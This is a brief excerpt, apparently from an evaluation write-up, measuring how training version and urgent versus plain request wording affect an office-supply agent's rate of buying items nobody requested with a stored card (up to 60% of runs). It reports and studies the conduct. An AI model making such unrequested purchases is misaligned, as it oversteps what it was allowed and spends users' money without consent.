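> We tested an office-supply agent with two versions of its training and two wordings of a request about a late delivery, keeping the system prompt and stored card the same. With training B, the agent bought something nobody had asked for in 60% of runs after the urgent request and 5% after the plain one. With training A, the rates were 6% and 2%. The urgent wording added 55 percentage points under training B (95% interval 44 to 66) and 4 points under training A (−1 to 9). Replacing training A with B added 54 points when the request was urgent (43 to 65) and 3 points when it was plain (−2 to 8). Because the effect of the wording depends heavily on the training, and vice versa, we do not give either a percentage share. Going back to training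 A would cut the rate for urgent requests from 60% to 6%. We tried only one urgent message and one system prompt, and we did not examine who was at fault.
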